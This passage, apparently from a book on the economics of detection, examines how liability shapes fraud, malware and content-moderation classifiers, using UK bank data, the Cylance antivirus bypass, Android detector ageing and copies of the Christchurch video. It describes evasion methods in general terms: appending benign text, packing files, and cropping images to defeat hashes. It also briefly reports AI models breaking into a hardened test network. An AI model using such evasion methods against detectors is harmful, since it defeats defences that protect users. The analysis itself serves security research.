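This calculation counts only one sale. If declining an honest customer also loses the merchant an average of £40 in future profit, a false decline costs £72 and the threshold rises to 39%. A company that sells a £132 software download loses almost nothing to fraud except the fee, so it should accept the payment unless the probability of fraud is above 132 / (132 + 15), or 90%. Different merchants could therefore be right to use different thresholds for the same stolen card. However, card networks penalise merchants that have too many chargebacks, which discourages the software company from setting its threshold so high.

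The bank that issued the card earns only a small fee on each purchase, while the merchant loses the sale if the bank declines it. A bank that has to cover fraud losses may therefore decline many legitimate payments, largely at the merchants' expense.

### Two kinds of fraud

In unauthorised fraud, a criminal uses somebody else's card or account. British banks refund almost all victims of card fraud, though they can often pass the loss from an online purchase on to the merchant. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the victim sends the money, for example as a deposit on a holiday flat that does not exist. For a long time, these victims bore their own losses, because the bank had only done what they asked.

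British banks have a better record on card fraud than on authorised push payment (APP) fraud. According to UK Finance, card fraud fell from 0.084% of card spending in 2016 to 0.057% in 2025, while the share of attempted card fraud that banks stopped, by value, rose from 61% to 69%. Losses to APP fraud rose from £420.7 million in 2020 to £576.4 million in 2025.

One would expect this if banks work harder on losses they have to cover, but APP fraud is also harder to detect. The customer logs in from the usual phone, passes every security check, and may insist that the payment is genuine when the bank calls. A fairer test would compare the same kind of fraud under two different liability rules.

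### Disputed cash withdrawals

Cash machines provided such a test decades ago. As Anderson and Moore noted, British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. The computer scientist Ross Anderson had made the comparison in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), which explained how the two countries' rules on disputed withdrawals came to differ. An American court had believed a customer who said she had not made a withdrawal, rather than the bank's experts, who said she must have. The Federal Reserve then made this the refund rule for all American banks. British courts and regulators were less demanding, so banks there could go on blaming customers, or their friends and relatives, for the "phantom withdrawals" customers complained about.

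Anderson put the cost of false claims under the generous refund rule at only about $15,000 a year for the average American bank, and credited the rule with encouraging banks to develop better security, including video.

By denying customers' complaints, British banks left themselves poorly informed about fraud. Most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, which the banks took as a sign that the customer had been careless, but thefts by staff at the local branch produce the same pattern. Banks that turned complaints away also kept no central record of them, so they could not follow how fraud was changing. In June 1992 a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. The official figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000 under pressure from a lawsuit, and Anderson guessed that the rate was 1 in 10,000.

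Anderson was not a neutral observer, because the customers in that lawsuit had hired him as an expert witness. In *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail*, Anderson (2015) summed up the case as 2,000 people suing 13 banks for £2 million. He also found that most of the frauds came from blunders in running the machines, not from clever attacks, so his comparison is better evidence about care and record-keeping than about classifiers. But records matter for classifiers too, because they can't learn to recognise frauds that the bank has recorded as customers' mistakes.

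Anderson argued in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. A PIN check, for example, can stop a thief, but it also gives the bank grounds for blaming the customer when a thief gets past it. A company that can use its security system to shift blame has less reason to care how well the system prevents fraud.

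### Chip cards

Chip cards moved losses between banks and merchants. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. A chip uses a secret key to compute a new code for each payment, so copies of old codes are useless. Banks had to issue new cards and shops had to buy new terminals, and neither gained much unless the other also switched. The card networks therefore changed their contracts, in Britain in 2005 and in the United States in 2015, so that the loss from a counterfeit card fell on whichever side had not adopted chips. If the bank had issued a chip card but the shop still swiped the stripe, the shop covered the loss.

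Counterfeiting has since become a minor problem in Britain. UK Finance attributes a long decline since 2008 to the adoption of chips there and abroad. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, and criminals typically use the remaining fakes in countries that still rely on magnetic stripes. The companies achieved this without getting better at telling suspicious spending from honest spending. The chip proves where a card came from, as the signatures that email providers now demand do for messages.

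A chip can't help when a customer types the card number into a web page. In 2025, remote purchases (online, by phone or by post) accounted for 71% of British card fraud losses, and counterfeit cards for less than 1%. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chip explains only part of the shift from counterfeit cards to remote purchases.

Banks then began to confirm many online payments with one-time passcodes, and criminals now trick cardholders into revealing them. The number of remote purchase frauds rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so the total loss hardly changed. UK Finance credits the passcodes and related checks for the smaller average loss. These checks seem to have worked much as the defences against image spam did, by making criminals do more work for the same money.

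### Britain's reimbursement rule

Since October 7, 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic APP fraud. Phoebe Seers of Reuters reported in June 2026 that no other country required this. The rule is the closest thing to an experiment on who should bear the loss. The Payment Systems Regulator, which introduced it, commissioned Frontier Economics to study its first year. The resulting *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes how the rule works.

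The victim's bank must normally pay the refund within five business days, and the bank that received the money must contribute half. The cap is £85,000 per claim, and the victim's bank may deduct up to £100. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay through Faster Payments, Britain's near-instant transfer system, or CHAPS, which handles large same-day transfers. A bank may refuse a customer who took too little care, for instance by ignoring its warnings, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rule does not cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, or most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

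Some banks were already refunding victims under an earlier voluntary code. Member firms refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, against 17% at firms outside the code (not counting TSB, which had its own refund guarantee). For members, the rule changed little about scams on their own customers. But it also made the banks that received the money liable, which was new for almost all of them. Scammers need accounts to collect the money, and they often borrow or rent these from people known as money mules. Previously, a bank that held hundreds of mule accounts had paid nothing for the scams that went through them.

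Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP fraud sent through Faster Payments fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, between 2023 and the first year of the rule. Losses fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million sent. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700, though it rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mostly in low-value scams. Banks refunded 65% of all APP losses in the study, up from 54%, but the total they refunded stayed about the same because fraud had fallen.

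The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that in the 18 months to March 2026, customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 qualified, and banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in qualifying cases. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Latest APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) reports that customers made about 15% fewer claims in the first year than in the year before.

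UK Finance's figures, which include international payments and larger businesses, suggest the opposite. The last row of the table comes from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | APP fraud losses | Cases | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | £485.2m | 207,372 | 59% |
| 2023 | £459.7m | 232,427 | 62% |
| 2024 | £484.0m | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576.4m | 248,070 | 61% |
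| January to June 2026 | £316m | 138,345 | 65% |

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

Much of the disagreement arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Victims of fake investments may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the investment scams in the 2025 figures probably began before the rule. These scams cost £221.5 million that year, twice as much as in 2023. Without them, UK Finance's total was £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. So late reporting accounts for the rise, but UK Finance's wider measure still doesn't show the fall that Frontier Economics found in domestic payments.

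The 22% rise in losses from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026 is also less alarming than it looks, because losses appear to have jumped in the middle of 2025 and then stayed level. PYMNTS's *Authorized Push Payment Fraud Losses in UK Rise 12%* gives £257.5 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves about £319 million of that year's total for the second half, roughly the same as in the first half of 2026.

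The best evidence that the rule worked comes from differences between firms. Frontier Economics found that the five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their size, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by at most 23%. Firms outside the voluntary code, whose liability rose most, were also more likely to report major new investment. One of them introduced new machine-learning models, began holding riskier payments for checks, and tightened its monitoring of incoming money after its chief executive led a review of fraud controls. It said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

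Some of this might have happened anyway. Firms with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next, and firms with weak controls have the most room to improve. Chance probably does not explain most of the difference between firms, since the worst receiving firms had fraud rates 25 to 40 times those of the best, though small firms' rates can vary a lot from year to year.

Fraud was also falling before the rule began. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) shows losses down 18% and cases down 13% in the first half of 2024 compared with a year earlier. Banks may have been preparing for the rule, since the regulator had published the final version in December 2023, but the fall might equally have had other causes. In October 2023 and again in October 2024, Britain extended its system for checking that the name on an account matches the payee. Banks also gained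 the legal power that second October to hold suspicious payments for several days. The rule applied to all firms at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with.

Frontier Economics also counted only losses that victims reported within six months, in order to compare like with like. This covers about 80% of the fraud by value but leaves out many of the slowest and most expensive scams. The missing cases could have fallen as much as the others or not at all.

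Scammers may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole rise, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million, but they were already climbing before the rule, and Frontier Economics's total includes many of these losses. The consumer group Which? also points to a sharp rise in scams that use transfers within the same bank, which the scheme does not cover either.

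On the other hand, fraud might have grown without the rule, because scammers gained better AI tools and people made more payments online. Frontier Economics concludes that the rule was at least partly responsible for the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the policy, which the evidence can't support.

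Competition between banks seems to have done much less. Since October 2023 the regulator has published figures on how well the largest banks prevent APP fraud and refund victims. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that the worst performers lost customers, and banks used the figures mainly to compare themselves with one another. Most bank customers don't know how well their bank stops scams until they fall for one, whereas email users notice spam every day.

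### What banks can and cannot detect

Scammers have also changed the stories they tell. In what UK Finance calls malicious redirection, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or supplier, but a criminal substitutes another account. A bank can detect this by checking the payee's name or noticing that the account is new. These scams made up more than half of APP losses in 2020 and just under a quarter in 2025.

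Scams in which victims pay the person they intended to pay have taken their place. The investment is fake or the goods never arrive, but the name matches and the customer confirms the payment. Losses from these scams rose 35% in 2025, to £437 million. Romance scams involve an average of nearly ten payments, usually starting with small amounts, so each payment looks much like the last. A bank's classifier has little evidence for detecting these scams, and raising the bank's liability doesn't provide more. Some of the missing evidence is on the social networks where many of these scams begin.

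Making receiving banks liable gave them a reason to look at evidence they already had. An account that suddenly takes in money from strangers and passes it on within minutes looks suspicious to the receiving bank, even if every sender believes the scammer's story. Many firms told Frontier Economics that they had introduced new monitoring of incoming payments, often with tools from outside companies. This monitoring uses information the sending bank does not have, so it is probably the clearest case in payments of liability leading to better discrimination.

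### Blocking more payments

A bank can also reduce fraud by stopping more payments, without getting better at telling which are fraudulent. The average purchase scam in 2025 was £671. If stopping an honest payment costs £20 in staff time and annoyed customers, a bank that refunds 17% of such losses, the average for firms outside the old code, expects to lose £114 on each scam it misses and should stop a payment when the probability of fraud is above about 15%. Under the new rule, the bank pays half of the refund, about £336, and the threshold falls below 6%. Fraud then goes down with the same classifier, but more honest customers have to wait or explain themselves.

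Banks can go further and close or refuse to open accounts for people they consider risky. Frontier Economics heard concerns that payment firms would drop higher-risk customers, and found that checks had become more intrusive in some cases, especially for cryptocurrency and international payments, suspected mule accounts and potentially vulnerable customers. Liability also gives banks a reason to dispute claims, as British banks did with phantom withdrawals. Across the market, banks rejected about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, but one firm rejected more than a quarter. Confirmed false claims made up 0.5% of claims by value, although a few firms suspect that the true figure has risen.

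Some evidence suggests that banks did more than lower their thresholds. Some banks described replacing simple limits on payment size with checks that depend on the type of scam, the amount and the customer. The number of Faster Payments also kept growing, which makes very large-scale blocking unlikely. But banks could stop one honest payment in a thousand without visibly affecting that total, and Frontier Economics had no count of honest payments that banks stopped or delayed. Without that count, nobody can tell how much of the fall in fraud came from better discrimination.

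The same gap affects the case for the rule as a whole. Frontier Economics subtracts banks' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for detection and prevention, from the £73 million fall in fraud, which leaves a gain of £17 million to £29 million. It did not estimate the cost to customers of delays and extra checks, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year before the rule began. If that forecast was right, the rule's net effect is between a loss of £8 million and a gain of £23 million a year, before counting any fraud that moved abroad.

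## Malware detection

When an antivirus product misses an infection, the customer usually bears the loss, so by the borne-share rule the company should care about misses only as far as its customers do. Email providers are in a similar position but filter well anyway, because users see the spam that gets through. Malware (malicious software), however, usually stays hidden, and a customer may not learn of an infection for months, if ever. So although antivirus companies face constant attackers, their customers can hardly judge the product.

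### How antivirus products recognise malware

The oldest method compares each new file with a list of signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. This causes few false alarms, but it works only after somebody has found the malware, and a small change to the file can defeat it. Antivirus products therefore add heuristics, which are rules of thumb for spotting suspicious files, and machine-learning classifiers that score files nobody has seen before.

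A classifier of this kind turns a file into a list of numbers, usually without running it, and works out how much they resemble those of known malware. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a large public collection of files for testing malware classifiers, uses 2,568 numbers for each Windows program. These record features such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, whether certain telling pieces of text appear, and details of any digital signature, including its date.

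Behavioural detection monitors what a program does as it runs. A program that opens hundreds of documents in a minute and replaces them with encrypted copies is probably ransomware, whatever its file looks like. But some damage may occur before the program is detected, and legitimate backup software can behave similarly. Attackers can also use the administrative tools already on the computer instead of their own programs, which the industry calls "living off the land".

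Malware authors have less freedom than spammers because a program with a few altered instructions will probably crash, while a message with a few odd words is still readable. Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a contest in which entrants had to get fifty malicious programs past up to three classifiers without stopping the programs from working. Malware authors can still add data that the computer never executes to the end of a file, or "pack" the program, which means compressing or encrypting its contents so that it unpacks itself when it runs. Both methods change much of what a file classifier measures without changing the program's behaviour.

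### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber showed that attackers could get malware past an antivirus product just by adding text to the files. The product, sold by BlackBerry's subsidiary Cylance, relied on a neural network to score files. Two Skylight researchers reverse-engineered it and found that it gave much better scores to files resembling one popular video game. They copied text from the game's main program and appended it to malicious files. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all ten of the top malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

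SC Media suggested that Cylance had given the game special treatment to avoid false alarms. If so, in fixing a mistake that customers would have complained about, the company created a much worse one that they could not see. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the bypass was a rediscovery of an old trick against spam filters, which was to add innocent words.

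Skylight published its findings without warning Cylance first (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). Cylance disputed that the bypass was "universal" and said it had worked about half the time in its own tests. It sent customers an automatic fix within three days. The company added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

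Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, was less confident in its public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). It expected no easy solution, because the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for tampering, and it advised vendors to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

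A three-day fix shows that an antivirus company can respond very quickly, but the pressure came from publicity. Criminals could have bought the same product and taken it apart the same way, and Raff and colleagues class the case among those in which a real attack may never have been confirmed. If criminals had found the weakness first, they would have had good reason to keep it secret.

### How detectors age

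Judging by research papers, Android malware detection once looked nearly solved, with F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score combines precision P, the share of alarms that are genuine, with recall R, the share of malware that the classifier catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In *TESSERACT* (2018), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued that two common mistakes had inflated these scores. Researchers shuffled files from different years before dividing them into training and test sets, so a classifier could train on later versions of the malware it then had to detect. Many also tested on an unrealistic ratio of malicious to harmless files.

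The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. It tested two well-known classifiers, Drebin and its neural-network version, DeepDrebin. In the time-ordered test, both were trained only on apps from 2014.

| Test | Drebin, F1 | DeepDrebin, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All years shuffled together | 0.85 | 0.84 |
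| Apps from 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Apps from 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Apps from 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Apps from 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

When the files were shuffled and 90% of them were malicious, both classifiers scored 0.98. This was because there were far fewer harmless apps for them to flag by mistake, not because they were better at recognising malware.

In the time-ordered test, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps over the four years and raised 3,201 false alarms. For the first two years, its precision held steady while its recall fell. Someone relying on it would have seen fewer alarms, with about the same share of them false, and might well have concluded that there was less malware.

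Kan and colleagues also tried to slow the decline by changing the mix of training files. When they raised the share of malware in Drebin's training set to 55%, its misses fell to 10,409 but its false alarms nearly quadrupled to 12,053, much as if they had lowered its detection threshold. The average F1 score rose only from 0.50 to 0.51.

Nobody updated these classifiers for four years, whereas antivirus companies update theirs all the time, so the results are best read as a measure of how much ageing the updates have to correct. The results are also old, and Kan and colleagues found less ageing in detectors for Windows programs and PDF files.

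### Files that every product missed

For EMBER2024, a more recent dataset, Joyce and colleagues collected 3.2 million files of six types between September 2023 and December 2024 from VirusTotal, a service that scans each file with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a fairly basic classifier on the first 52 weeks and tested it on the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware with a false alarm rate of 1%, and its performance showed little sign of declining over those 12 weeks.

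Half the files in that test were malicious. If only one new file in 1,000 were malicious, which is closer to what an office might see, the same classifier would raise about 945 genuine alarms and 9,990 false ones for every million files. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false alarm rate below 0.1%.

The collection also includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the 70 products detected at first, but that at least five flagged when VirusTotal rescanned them a month or more later. The classifier's average precision, taken across all levels of recall, was 0.572 on these files, compared with 0.997 in the ordinary test. It was 0.899 on 75 malware families absent from the training data.

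Part of the drop to 0.572 occurred because only about 2% of the files in that test were malicious, so the same false alarm rate lowered precision more. But malware was even rarer in the test of new families, and the classifier did far better there, so the evasive files were also harder to recognise. On a measure that doesn't depend on the share of malware, a malicious file scored lower than a harmless one in 4.6% of random pairs with the evasive files, compared with well under 1% in the ordinary test.

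The people who wrote those files presumably had commercial products in mind, since the researchers' classifier did not yet exist. The classifier also struggled with the files, which suggests that what gets a file past one detector often works on others. Commercial classifiers may do better than this basic one, but its results may also be too favorable. Joyce and colleagues label a file harmless if no product detects it after at least 30 days, so any malware that the whole industry still misses counts as harmless software.

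### A market for lemons

In Akerlof's used-car market, described earlier, owners of good cars withdraw because buyers can't recognise quality and won't pay for it. The quality of those cars is already fixed, but an antivirus company can decide how good to make its product, so the same problem affects how much it spends on quality.

Suppose a weak product lets ten infections a year into an office with 1,000 computers, and a strong one lets in five. Each infection costs the office £5,000, so the strong product is worth £25 more per computer, and it costs £15 more to make. Buyers who could tell the two apart would pay for the strong one. If they can't, and half the products on sale are strong, they will pay at most £12.50 more than they would for a product they knew to be weak. The maker of the strong product then earns £2.50 less per computer than it would by making a weak one, so it cuts its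 spending or leaves the market. A smaller share of the remaining products is strong, so buyers will pay even less.

Experience doesn't help an office much in telling a weak product from a strong one. If offices notice one infection in five, an office with the weak product will see about two a year and an office with the strong product about one. In roughly 40% of years, the weak product will look at least as good by chance.

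Some organisations do not notice attacks. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, August 2026) described two exercises in which staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency attacked organisations to test them. They gained control deep inside both organisations' networks. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, and the other detected nothing. If the attackers had been criminals, the second organisation would have had no reason to complain to its suppliers.

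### Independent tests

Buyers usually rely on laboratories to judge quality for them. AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria expose products to recent malware and dangerous web pages, check how often they block harmless software, and measure how much they slow the computer down. These tests help buyers avoid bad products, but like the VBSpam tests of email filters, they don't include attackers who adapt to the particular product under test. Laboratories also can't test products on malware that nobody has discovered.

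MITRE, an American non-profit that runs security programmes for the government, tried to make its tests more like a real attack. Since 2019 its staff have re-enacted the methods of known hacking groups step by step and recorded what each product detected. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares this to an open-book exam, since MITRE announces the threat in advance and vendors can adjust their products during the test. MITRE does not rank the products, so the vendors do it themselves. In 2023 Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft also claimed 100% by counting detections differently.

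In 2024 MITRE added more harmless activity to its test to make it realistic. Some vendors responded by lowering their alert thresholds, which raised their detection scores but also triggered alerts on all kinds of harmless activity, enough to have overwhelmed a real security team.

The 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations included a test in which all the activity was harmless. *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, by Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. In the detection tests, Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts where CrowdStrike and ESET generated a handful, though customers might not see all the less serious ones. MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to distinguish legitimate administration from the attack, which shows how well living off the land, in which attackers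 use a system's own tools, can work.

Meanwhile vendors were leaving. The figures below are from Techzine.

| Round | Vendors taking part | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | average 75% |
| 2023 | 29 | average 73% |
| 2024 | 19 | two thirds of vendors below 50% |
| 2025 | 11 | average almost 100% |

Techzine attributes the jump in 2025 to the departure of weaker participants, but some of the strongest left too. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft left to put all its resources into its internal security programme and new products. SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks gave much the same reason three months later.

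Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that the test takes a lot of vendors' time. He also conceded, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), that his team might have made it too hard and had let its yearly forum with vendors lapse. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the tests had turned into "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike took part anyway and announced 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives (CrowdStrike, 2025). SecurityWeek quoted a warning that a vendor claiming 100% has probably selected its best results, used unrealistic settings, or treated the exercise as a competition.

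The three large vendors probably weren't hiding bad products, since all three had advertised excellent results in earlier rounds. But companies of their size could have found the staff if they had expected to lose many customers by staying away. Forrester says that many security professionals struggle to interpret the results, which may be why the vendors felt safe leaving. Their departure also makes it easier for weaker companies to stay away without raising suspicion, because buyers can't conclude much from another company's absence when Microsoft is missing too.

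Vendors still take part in some tests. *SE Labs Q1 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), published by AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body, lists Microsoft and CrowdStrike among ten participants in a test by SE Labs, a British laboratory. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that SE Labs is also running a new test called PIVOT, with results due in January 2027. PIVOT imitates complete attacks and records whether a product stopped the intruder or only detected it. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Sophos have joined. Analysts from the research firms Forrester and Gartner will check the evidence before publication, which may help with the problem of interpretation.

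### Who needs a robust classifier?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not pay for robust machine learning. They base this partly on a break-even calculation like Samsinger and colleagues', but with simpler assumptions: every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and a robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the most accuracy worth giving up for robustness is the ordinary model's accuracy times the share of inputs that are attacks. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, that is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. If an error on an attack costs ten times as much as any other error, the robust model needs to be only about 86% accurate. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, and add that training a robust model can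 take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing.

Their better argument is that attackers usually have easier methods than studying the classifier. Malware authors, for example, can pack their files with ready-made tools. Defenders also have easier options than building a robust model. They can limit who may query the model, have people check a random sample of its decisions, and retrain it often enough that an attack built for the old version stops working.

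Antivirus companies are an exception to this advice. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight published cases and found that robust machine learning helped most where an attacker could examine the model itself, either because of an earlier break-in or because the company had shipped the model to its customers. Cylance had shipped its model, and they call robust methods one of the only viable remedies in its case. They also make exceptions for banks, governments and companies that supply models for other companies' products.

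*"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) concludes that real attackers mostly use simple tricks, whereas many academic attacks compute gradients, working out mathematically which small changes to an input will lower its score fastest. Phishing pages that had troubled a commercial detector, for example, included some with blurred and cropped company logos. The Cylance bypass took skill to discover, but anyone could then have used it by pasting text into a file.

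The evidence that most attacks take little effort comes from attacks that somebody noticed, and a subtle attack that works may leave no trace. Still, if most attacks are low-effort, they mainly push companies to resist low-effort attacks, by updating quickly and adding layers such as behavioural detection. An antivirus company can do this well and still have a classifier that fails against someone who studies it closely.

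### What cheap AI changes

AI may be making close study easier. In December 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute had hardened the network and planted no route for them to find. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identified the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If models like these can also reverse-engineer an antivirus product, many more criminals could do what Skylight did.

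More frequent attacks on the models themselves would weaken the case against robust models. Raff and colleagues predicted that attacking the model would eventually become the easiest way in, once companies had fixed their ordinary weaknesses. By their arithmetic, if attacks rose from 1% to 5% of inputs, the accuracy worth giving up for robustness would rise from 0.95 to 4.75 percentage points.

The finding about cheap tricks is harder to overturn, because AI makes those tricks cheaper too. Suppose AI cut the cost of reverse-engineering a classifier from £20,000 to £200, and the cost of packing a file from £20 to £2. Criminals would still try packing first, but those whose packed files were detected could now afford to reverse-engineer the classifier.

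Detectors becoming outdated faster could be a bigger problem. The EMBER2024 classifier detected new versions of known malware well, but new families less well. If AI lets criminals write a new family as easily as they now modify an old one, detectors will need updating more often. The British test tells us little about this because it measured whether models could break into a network, not whether they could write malware that classifiers miss.

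Vendors can use the same models to attack their own classifiers before release. The CERT Coordination Center advised them to do this in 2019, when the tools were much cruder. Customers have no easy way to find out which vendors do this.

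## Posts and advertisements on social platforms

Millions of people may see the hostile material that a social platform fails to catch, whereas antivirus customers rarely see what their product misses. Even so, the platform may have little reason to remove it. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has to recognise hostile material in both users' posts and paid advertisements. It rarely compensates the victims of either, so it bears only a small share of the losses. When it blocks a scam advertisement, it also gives up the advertiser's money.

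### Matching known files

A platform can stop a harmful picture or video most easily when it has already banned the same file. It turns each banned file into a hash, a short string of digits that serves as a fingerprint, and compares the hash of every new upload with the hashes of banned files.

An exact hash depends on every bit of the file. Identical copies always have the same hash and different files practically never do, so there are almost no false alarms. But if someone changes one pixel or saves the video again at lower quality, the hash is completely different and the match fails.

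A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then records a 1 for each square brighter than average and a 0 for each darker one, giving a string of 64 bits. Resizing a picture hardly changes which squares are brighter than average, so the platform can treat two pictures as copies if their strings differ in only a few places. For a video, it can hash a series of frames.

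Allowing more differences between strings catches more edited copies but also produces more false matches. If unrelated pictures had random strings, two of them would differ in 10 places or fewer about once in 100 million pairs. A platform that allowed 10 differences and compared 10 million uploads a day with 800 banned pictures would then get about 80 false matches a day. Allowing 15 would produce nearly 100,000. Real systems use longer hashes to reduce false matches. Attackers respond by cropping the picture, flipping it or adding a border, which moves everything relative to the grid and changes many bits at once.

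### Copies of the Christchurch video

On March 15, 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook vice-president Guy Rosen wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (2019) that the live broadcast had fewer than 200 views and that nobody reported it while it was running. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. By the time Facebook removed the video, it had been viewed about 4,000 times and somebody had posted a link to a copy on 8chan, an online message board.

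Facebook hashed the original so that its systems could block anything that looked similar. In the first 24 hours it blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more that had got through. So matching stopped roughly 80% of the copies Facebook knows about. The true share was probably lower, because neither figure includes copies it never found.

The 300,000 copies got through largely because the video kept changing. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Rosen blamed some of them on a core group who kept re-editing the video to defeat detection. Many other people made matching harder without meaning to, by filming a television with a phone or recording their screens. Websites also re-cut the video to attract visitors. Rosen wrote that official propaganda from the Islamic State group had been easier to block because few people outside a circle of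 committed followers shared it and mainstream media did not rebroadcast it.

Facebook then used the soundtrack to identify copies of the video, since filming a screen usually preserves the sound. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that the company also shared more than 800 versions with other companies through an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. Once one company has found a new version, the others can block it with very little effort.

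Hashes could not have caught the original broadcast, since nobody had seen it before. Catching it required a classifier, and Facebook's did not detect it. Rosen said this was because such attacks are rare, which left few examples to train on, and because live video games look similar. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day. If it had 5 million, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have sent reviewers 5,000 harmless broadcasts every day to find an event that might happen once a year.

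Facebook also made the task easier by banning the video outright, even when people shared it to condemn the attack or as part of a news report. A hash can identify a video but not why someone posted it. Under a total ban the reason does not matter, so every true match is a correct removal. Wrongly removing a few news clips did Facebook very little harm, while each surviving copy added to a worldwide scandal. Facebook therefore had good reason to block aggressively, even though it owed the victims' families nothing for the copies it missed.

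### Coded spellings

Few moderation decisions can be made by matching hashes, because most abusive posts are new sentences with no existing hash. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, platforms in the early 2000s relied on lists of forbidden words, which users easily evaded with misspellings and slang.

Misspellings are a smaller problem than new words. Software can turn "k1ll" back into "kill", much as spam filters undo disguised drug names, but it can't do that with "unalive", which many people now use instead of "kill" or "suicide". A classifier has to learn what the new word means from the posts that contain it, and by then some users will have switched to another.

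Unlike honest email senders, innocent users of social platforms have a reason to disguise words. People who have lost a friend to suicide also write "unalive", because they expect the platform to hide posts that use the ordinary word. Suppose a code word starts out 20 times as common in abusive posts as in innocent ones. If innocent users adopt it until it is only twice as common, it gives the classifier a tenth as much evidence of abuse. A platform that removes too many innocent posts therefore makes its classifier worse.

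### Meta's decision to miss more

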